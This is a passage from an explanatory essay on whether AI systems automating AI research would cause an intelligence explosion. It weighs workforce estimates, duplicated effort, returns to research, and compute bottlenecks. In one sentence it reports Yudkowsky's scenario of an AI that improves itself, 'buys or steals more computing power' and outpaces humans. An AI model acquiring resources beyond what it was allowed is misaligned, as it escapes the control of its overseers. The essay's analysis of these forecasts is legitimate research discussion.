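These multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50, partly for a round number and partly because he worries he has overestimated. He doesn't derive the 20,000 either. If the last two factors were 1 instead of 2, the copies would work at 15 times human speed and be equivalent to 300,000 researchers.

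Bostrom noted that computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons. The factor of five is much smaller because a model needs many operations to produce even one word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from the computing power that a company already has. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

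10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They conclude that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher will cost about as much to run as today's models. The 500,000 tokens are how much existing models wrote in the time allowed, not how much a model would have to write to do a top researcher's work. If that work took 100 times as much computing, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers and the lowest to 20,000. Genewein and colleagues think more advanced systems may need much more computing. But a high cost might not last. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI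 performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and at that rate a hundredfold difference would disappear in less than two years.

The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI, whose approach Chan and colleagues follow, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of what a human brain uses gives only about 100,000. All these figures include the computing power that serves customers, so a company would have to shut down its chatbot to use the whole workforce for research.

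Even the lowest of these numbers would be a very large research staff. Although one more good researcher changes little, tens of thousands might change a great deal, as long as they don't all do the same work.

### Duplicated work

Two teams that unknowingly write the same paper have produced one paper. Economists often allow for this by making the speed of research proportional to the amount of labour raised to a power, *λ* (lambda). If a company's labour grows from *L*₀ to *L*, research speeds up by a factor of:

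(*L* / *L*₀)^*λ*

Doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many researchers when *λ* is 1, and four times as many when *λ* is ½. Suppose a company replaces its 1,000 researchers with a million copies of the same ability working at human speed, so that labour grows by a factor of 1,000. It could instead use 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed. That is only 20 times as many workers as before, and running them faster adds no duplication, so the speed-up is 50 × 20^*λ*.

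| *λ* | Speed-up from a million copies at human speed | Speed-up from 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 178 | 473 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 224 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 106 |

The equivalent of a million researchers can therefore mean very different things, depending on how much of that comes from speed. The right-hand column is too favourable, because Greenblatt's factor of 50 includes better coordination as well as speed, and because experiments don't run 50 times as fast just because the researchers do.

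Nobody knows the right value of *λ*. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get 1.4, which would mean that additional researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. But those estimates cover a period when computing power was also growing fast, which may have caused some of the gains. Chan and colleagues also warn that such formulas may fail for extremely large amounts of labour.

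Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks adding researchers can speed up research only so much, whereas any *λ* above zero implies that a company could make research as fast as it liked by adding enough people. Trammell imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, usually over several rounds. A field can use only so many researchers at any moment, and raising that limit takes better tools for dividing up work and combining the results.

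Copies have an advantage here, because they can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and records without years of training. They also won't leave to found a rival company. But copies that are all alike tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr.

Small teams of AI agents already duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents were rewriting a piece of software in low-level code and could read each other's notes and finished attempts. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents had each built the same two features, and neither duplicate improved the best score. When they built the first feature, neither agent could yet see the other's attempt. For the second, one agent had claimed the feature in the shared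 notes, but the other would have had to reread the right note to find out.

The benefit of using a team of agents varies by task. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with one. The four did better on three of four tasks, by 21% in one case, but no better on the fourth, which was AI research. Better organisation can help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs for AI chips that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those written by agents working independently.

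Working in teams seems to speed agents up more than it improves their results. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the full organisation scored 39.0% and a single agent scored 23.8%. But across a wider set of tests, a single agent that kept working until it had written as much as the whole organisation got about four fifths of the organisation's gain. The organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time. *Avalon-M1* also notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Very large teams can do important work, at least in mathematics, though this doesn't show how much a team of 1,000 would have achieved.

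### Whether numbers can replace talent

The formula with *λ* also treats all research labour as interchangeable, so if one researcher is worth a thousand beginners, a thousand beginners can replace that researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this is implausible for AI research. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates which tasks AI can do from how much it gets done on them, so extra copies can't make up for a missing ability.

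Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2002, arguing that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

Numbers can sometimes replace talent, though. Suppose that each student has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an important idea in a given year. If a million students work independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will find it. If each student's chance is zero, a million students won't help. Somebody also has to pick the good idea out of a million proposals. A computer can often do this for mathematical proofs, but no company can train a separate model to test each of a million ideas about AI research.

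The history of science is harder to interpret. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reports that the number of scientists probably grew more than a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, while the number of significant advances stayed about the same. The reader blames poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others write. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and one doubts that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. If the pattern arose because the remaining discoveries are harder, progress would have slowed without the additional scientists.

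Tadepalli's objection is a reason to improve a mediocre system rather than copy it. Chan and colleagues think it possible that no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius. If so, improving the system enough to make every copy a genius would be worth more than any increase in the number of copies.

### How good a single copy has to be

A million copies of an average adult would add nothing to AI research until they had learned to do it. At 50 times human speed, a ten-year education would take about ten weeks, and the company would have to educate only one copy, which it could then duplicate. This would work only if the system could keep what it learned and had enough talent for the subject.

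Copies of an AI system that programs well would be useful straight away. But if people still have to do half the research, the research can go at most twice as fast, however many copies are running.

To take over the research, the copies, or specialised versions of them, must do every part of the job about as well as a professional AI researcher, including choosing experiments and noticing when a result is wrong. They do not have to surpass the best human, because the company can get the rest of the improvement from numbers and speed. If progress depends on rare ideas that ordinary professionals never have, the copies would have to be about as good as the best researchers, which is the level Greenblatt assumes. Until they are, a company could have its few exceptional people choose the directions and let the copies do everything else, but research could go no faster than those people could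 decide what to do next.

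## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A company that replaced a thousand human researchers with AI equivalent to a million would speed up its research at first. Progress might then continue at the new pace, or slow down as the easy discoveries ran out. It would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slowed it down.

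Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the disputed quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI puts its thinking into building a larger, faster or better-designed successor, and the return is the extra thinking the successor can do. Yudkowsky again compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and output doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late, from the decay of the reaction's products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced that average, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, a gain that has to wait for a new chip factory is like a late neutron, and a gain from rewriting software is like an immediate one.

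If *k* is below 1, Yudkowsky calls the result a fizzle. This would happen if ability grew only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that put in 1,000 units of effort would get back about 6.91. Reinvesting those would raise the return to about 6.915, and later rounds would add even less. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI systems gradually take over more of the world's work and the economy grows faster, but no single system matters much. If *k* is far above 1, the first AI that can profitably reinvest its own thinking improves its software, buys or steals more computing power, and surpasses humans before anyone has built a new chip factory.

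Yudkowsky argued for the last of these partly from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. Humans then went from farming to computers without being able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could make such changes to itself. But the evolutionary record is evidence of how hard the improvements were for natural selection, and engineers may find them easier or harder.

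### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover point

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high for organisations, since people work hard at improving them, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Recalcitrance might be very low for AI, for instance if engineers were missing only one last idea.

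At first, people supply nearly all the optimisation power. Bostrom called the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement the "crossover". *Superintelligence 6*, the part of Grace's reading guide on this chapter, uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from it. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly everything for its employees, a 10% improvement would make them almost 10% more productive, and Google would have reached the crossover.

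Bostrom expected AI to attract much more interest and money once it reached human level, and the AI's own contribution to grow rapidly after the crossover. He did not expect recalcitrance to rise much, so he concluded that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within minutes to years. The guide disputes the first part of this argument, because projects often attract more effort without coming close to supplying most of their own inputs. Bostrom also thought that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the whole internet or by running on much more hardware, but developers would probably have done both before AI reached human level. Companies did train language models on much of the internet, using enormous numbers of chips, well before the models could do research.

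The ratio is true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever resistance makes the equation hold. How fast the system improves depends partly on how recalcitrance changes as its intelligence grows. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures follow if outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, the system starts out contributing as much effort as everyone else combined, and it becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the same system only triples its intelligence in 18 months and needs more than 13 years to increase it a thousandfold. The explosion in this model therefore comes from the assumption that improvement gets easier, which is the point in dispute.

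### The returns model

More recent work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, it replaces intelligence with something easier to measure, software efficiency, written *A*. When *A* doubles, a company gets the same results from half the computing power. The equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

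The left side is how fast efficiency improves. On the right, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work, as before. The new exponent, *β*, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "fishing-out effect", because the easiest fish are caught first.

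Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the percentage improvement per month or year:

growth rate = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as *A* rises. This usually happens in science, where a field needs more and more people to keep up its pace.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Its labour is then the number of copies it can run, which is its computing power, *C*, multiplied by its efficiency:

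*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

*A* now appears with a single exponent, *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is larger than *β*, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If *β* is larger, every gain lowers it. Forecasters usually write the condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

*r* = *λ* / *β*

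Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate when *r* is exactly 1, and slows down when *r* is below 1.

In the simplest case, no work is duplicated and *λ* is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^*β* times as much work as the last, but twice as many copies are available to do it. Because *β* is 1/*r* in this case, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, *β* is ½, and the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work but only 0.71 times as long. If *r* is ½, *β* is 2, and the next doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long.

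The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which is about a thousandfold gain in efficiency, if the first one took six months.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | about 3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years |
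| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | about 12 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | over 500 years |

Near the threshold, an explosion and a fizzle differ less than those words suggest. A loop with an *r* of 0.8 slows down over time but still produces a thousandfold gain in about 12 years, compared with about three years for a loop with an *r* of 1.2.

When *r* is 2, the doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into less than 21 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation might still describe AI progress well over a very wide range of efficiency before some limit takes over, just as an animal population can grow exponentially for years before it runs short of food. The infinity also depends on the exact equation. Ord shows that if efficiency improves at a speed of *A* × log *A*, growth keeps accelerating forever but never becomes infinite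 at any date.

Papers differ in what they call *r*. Most papers on this subject use it for *λ*/*β*, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent on *A* in the equation for speed, 1 + *λ* − *β*. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, and they are equal when *β* is 1. But when *λ* is 1 and *β* is 2, *λ*/*β* is ½ and Ord's *r* is 0.

The model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not its quality, and Ord points out that this isn't really an intelligence explosion. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive. Chan and colleagues offer another reading, in which *A* is the efficiency of training, so a higher *A* means that the same amount of computing produces a more capable model, not more copies. This reading gives the same equations if each gain in capability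 is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call questionable.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing *λ* or *β* separately. If efficiency has grown at a constant percentage rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* is 1.5.

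Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They found that AI software had improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, and estimated *r* to be between 1 and 4.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in the Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and a value above 1 would mean that progress accelerates. But the 90% intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1. Only the interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above it.

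Chan and colleagues calculated what the average of these estimates would imply if AI took over all the research. With *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from recent estimates of software progress, and add up nine of them to be safe:

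4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year's progress at the old pace would therefore take about five weeks.

This result depends on the separate values of *λ* and *β* as well as on their ratio. The *λ* of 1.40 is implausible for a very large workforce, where researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were 0.5 and *r* stayed the same, *β* would be 0.36, and each doubling would take 91% as long as the last. It would then take nearly four years for progress to become ten times as fast, and efficiency would have to rise about 15-millionfold for that to happen, which may not be possible. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but even when it does, the acceleration can be quite slow.

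Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their own data. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which were borrowed from computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for efficiency over the whole period, so they had to assume steady progress.

Another estimate measures research effort by one company's inputs. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, and *r* comes out at about 0.96. This estimate also omits research done outside the company. Academic staff and computing probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort and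 raise *r*.

Progress in chess programs is much better documented, because their ratings show how good they were at each date. A 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho estimated *r* at 0.83, with a range from about 0.53 to 1.12. The central estimate for the field with the best data is therefore below the threshold, though chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

All these numbers describe periods when computing power was growing rapidly, but the loop is supposed to run on a fixed amount of it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments need computing as well as researchers, each of their estimates falls by a factor of about three, to below 1. However, Chan and colleagues note that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools, and these would raise *r*.

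The equation may also not hold during an intelligence explosion. Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply both many times over. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistics of this kind won't resolve much, and that experiments would help more. One experiment would measure how much of past software progress came from better training data. If most of it did, they would think an explosion less likely, although AI can also help to produce and filter data.

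### Two conditions instead of one

The returns model assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli considers the case where people still do part of it, and finds that both AI's efficiency and its capability have to improve fast enough. Efficiency here means how much research AI gets done per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, and capability means the share of research tasks it can do at all.

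Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in a company's research project. If only its efficiency improves, the people doing the other 10% soon limit the project's pace. If only its capability improves, AI takes over the remaining tasks too, but the company has to spread the same chips over more work and gets no additional AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, the slower of these two kinds of improvement determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so the returns figure for each has to exceed 1.

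For efficiency, Tadepalli again divides growth in efficiency by growth in research effort. He estimates efficiency growth at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, which means a factor of about 2.5, and growth in research staff at 0.86, a factor of about 2.4. The returns are:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when the loop needs at least 2.

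Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. On tests by the evaluation group METR, the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He infers from how long METR's 96 tasks take skilled people that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do 10% of the research, one doubling would reduce this to 4%. This gives returns on capability of 3.45, far above the threshold.

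The capability figure relies on stronger assumptions than the efficiency figure. It is based on the assumption that only a task's length makes it hard for AI, so that a model with an eight-hour time horizon can do every shorter task in AI research. But a model may be able to write code for eight hours and still be worse than a person at noticing, in ten minutes, that an experiment is not worth running. If a few such tasks cannot be automated for years, the share of the work that people have to do will shrink more slowly than we would expect from the time horizons.

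To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from the range the evidence supports. In 95% of the runs, the returns on efficiency fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and those on capability between 0.60 and 8.22.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
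| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an intelligence explosion, given input ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. He warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor for a precise probability. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use. In the model, people always do some of the research, so it can't show what would happen if AI did all of it.

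He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The pace of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Published figures for that pace differ enormously. According to one of Tadepalli's sources, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, excluding hardware improvements. Another study retrained older kinds of model with and without particular inventions, and found that most of the gains appeared only when researchers also scaled up the computing. The remaining gains came to about 9% a year. Using the first figure alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.4,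 and using the second would give about 0.1, so the choice between these studies largely determines whether to expect an explosion.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with people who predict an explosion, because their claim is extraordinary. They predict that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. But many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. A 1960 model of world population, fitted to a long period of accelerating growth, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

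His main reason to expect the same of AI is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, because keeping chips improving at the same pace took many more researchers and much more money. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the argument, even a small decline matters after enough rounds of self-improvement. If productivity fell by 5% each round, it would be at about 8% of its original level after 50 rounds.

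The returns model already includes this decline, as *β*, but in the model the workforce also grows each round. Thorstad's chip example shows how much difference this can make. Chips that double in capacity every two years double about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, so *r* was about 5 by that measure. If each doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would have grown about three-millionfold, when eighteenfold was enough to maintain the pace. The true *r* for labour is lower, because effort here is measured as spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Still, an eighteenfold fall in research productivity is compatible with an explosion.

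This doesn't refute Thorstad. Drug research has become so much less productive that a similar loop there might well have died out, and the estimates for AI software are far below the figure for chips. His point about sustained growth also still holds, because *r* has to stay above 1 as efficiency increases, and past data can't show how long it will. But how extraordinary the claim is depends on how far the growth has to go. Ten doublings of efficiency, about a thousandfold gain, might be enough to transform AI research, although they would not make machines a thousand times as intelligent as people.

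Tom Davidson and a co-author make a similar reply in *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper on recent criticisms of this kind. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and say that the weak one has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong growth assumptions with evidence from machine learning.

In the discussion of their paper, a reader objected that AI companies need exponential increases in computing for steady gains in accuracy, so doubling the computing won't double the research. This is close to Yudkowsky's fizzle. The co-author replied that a second copy of an AI researcher works on a different question rather than answering the same one more accurately. A company that hires more engineers also has to settle for progressively less talented people, while every copy of its best engineer is equally good.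 The reader accepted this for a few copies, but not for a whole company of them, because the copies would share blind spots. The reply also works only while the company has enough separate questions worth working on.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist who correctly predicted how cheap solar power would become, argues against an explosion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates from current data that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that companies have to spend exponentially more to keep up the present pace, and may need better AI to avoid slowing down. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far, but says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

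Naam's estimate and a central *r* above 1 can both be true, because the estimates of *r* describe what would happen after AI had taken over the research, while data from 2026 come from companies where people still did much of it. In Christiano's picture of gradual automation, AI speeds up research only slightly until it does most of the work, so the feedback should look weak for most of the transition. Chan and colleagues, who cite the same economic model that Naam uses, agree that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. If they are right, a fivefold or tenfold shortfall could close within a few model generations. If the gains come mainly from growing budgets, as Naam argues, the shortfall could last much longer.

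The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, takes no side and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" to people today even without an intelligence explosion. He may be right about how capable AI will become, but governments would have far less time to write and pass laws on such systems if most of the progress came within a year and a half.

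## Experiments, computing power and the time each round takes

An *r* above 1 means that AI labour grows fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty of research, but the extra labour may still lack the chips and time it needs. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea is any good, which takes both, and a better model can't help with the research until it has been trained. Either limit could hold back a loop that the returns model predicts will accelerate.

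### Labour without extra chips

Suppose a company tests 100 ideas a month, and each test uses a hundredth of its monthly research computing. It then replaces its staff with AI equivalent to a thousand times as many researchers, but buys no more chips. If each test needs as much computing as before, the company can still test only 100 ideas a month. Those ideas may be better, since the AI can put far more work into choosing them. But if the AI finds a way to test ideas with a thousandth of the computing, the company can test 100,000 a month.

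Economists use a standard formula for cases between these extremes. If labour *L* and computing power *C* both start at 1 and matter equally at first, the pace of research is:

pace = (½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. If it is negative, the inputs are complements, and *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with *C* fixed at 1 the pace cannot exceed ½^(1/*ρ*). If *ρ* is positive, the inputs are substitutes and the pace has no maximum. If *ρ* is zero, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1 / (1 − *ρ*), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

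| *ρ* | *σ* | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

Epoch AI once used an estimate from American manufacturing, where *ρ* is about −0.4, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would be short-lived. If AI research worked like manufacturing, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress six times as fast.

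Limited computing power can greatly reduce the gain from extra labour even when it sets no maximum on research speed. If computing counts for two thirds of research instead of half, a thousand times the labour makes research only ten times as fast when *ρ* is zero. The same assumption brought all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* below 1.

### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *σ* for AI research. They collected figures on staff, pay, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year.

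Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ* from how companies respond to prices. When computing becomes cheaper compared with researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per researcher. If a 1% change in the relative price changes computing per researcher by 2%, *σ* is 2. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make computing and labour strong substitutes.

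Their second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to a frontier training run, one of the largest the company carries out, so the computing each experiment needs grows in proportion to those runs. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay over the period. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't manage without them. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

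If the first estimate is right, computing is no obstacle and an explosion depends on *r*, as before. If the second is right, an explosion requires *β* to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as the field advances. Even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Better algorithms wouldn't remove the computing limit, because they would make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same proportion. The company could still run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before.

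The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu didn't have yearly figures for research computing, so they used a news report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training computing as on research computing in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. When they used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

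According to figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That ratio is 27 times as high as the one Whitfill and Wu used, although the experiments include any training that didn't directly contribute to a public product. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive.

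### Whether smaller experiments would do

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies to the manufacturing argument. He thinks abundant AI labour would learn more from the same chips by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the software. A washing machine factory with a thousand times as many workers has no comparable way to get more out of its machines. Davidson adds that the ratio of labour to equipment usually varies only about twofold in the economic studies, and that they count additional workers, not smarter or faster ones.

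He concludes that *ρ* probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the limit on computing would therefore make little difference early in an explosion. By the formula above, a thousand times the labour would make research 10 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0. Either speed would transform AI research. Davidson still gives only a 10–40% chance that, despite the limit on computing, software alone could increase effective compute 100,000-fold within a year.

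A reader of his essay raised a further objection to treating labour and computing as strong complements. Over 13 years, the computing available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold, and labour perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If neither were much use without the other, labour should have become so scarce that more computing hardly helped, yet companies kept spending heavily on chips. This is good evidence that labour and raw computing are not strong complements, but much weaker evidence about labour and frontier-sized experiments, because training runs also grew enormously.

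Davidson has a separate answer for near-frontier experiments. The number that the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and he says it did not.

His answer assumes that the measured software progress came from new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that much of it may have come from using older ideas at a larger scale. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models between 2012 and 2023. Removing individual inventions from a small modern model explained less than a tenfold gain. The largest contribution they found came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over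 its predecessor grows with the amount of computing. In their experiments, that advantage was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated that it would be about 350-fold with the amount of computing typical of notable models by 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's growing advantage by testing models of several sizes and following the trend. These models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. The result supports Davidson's view that good researchers can learn about large models from small ones, although a company that had judged the transformer by a single small test would have greatly underestimated it.

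Such extrapolations can also fail. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Their rule worked well at the sizes they had tested but gave large models too little data, and other researchers corrected it two years later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. Later studies attributed the faulty rule both to the small size of the original models and to mistakes such as leaving out some of the parameters. More careful researchers could have avoided those mistakes without more chips.

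### An experiment that could settle it

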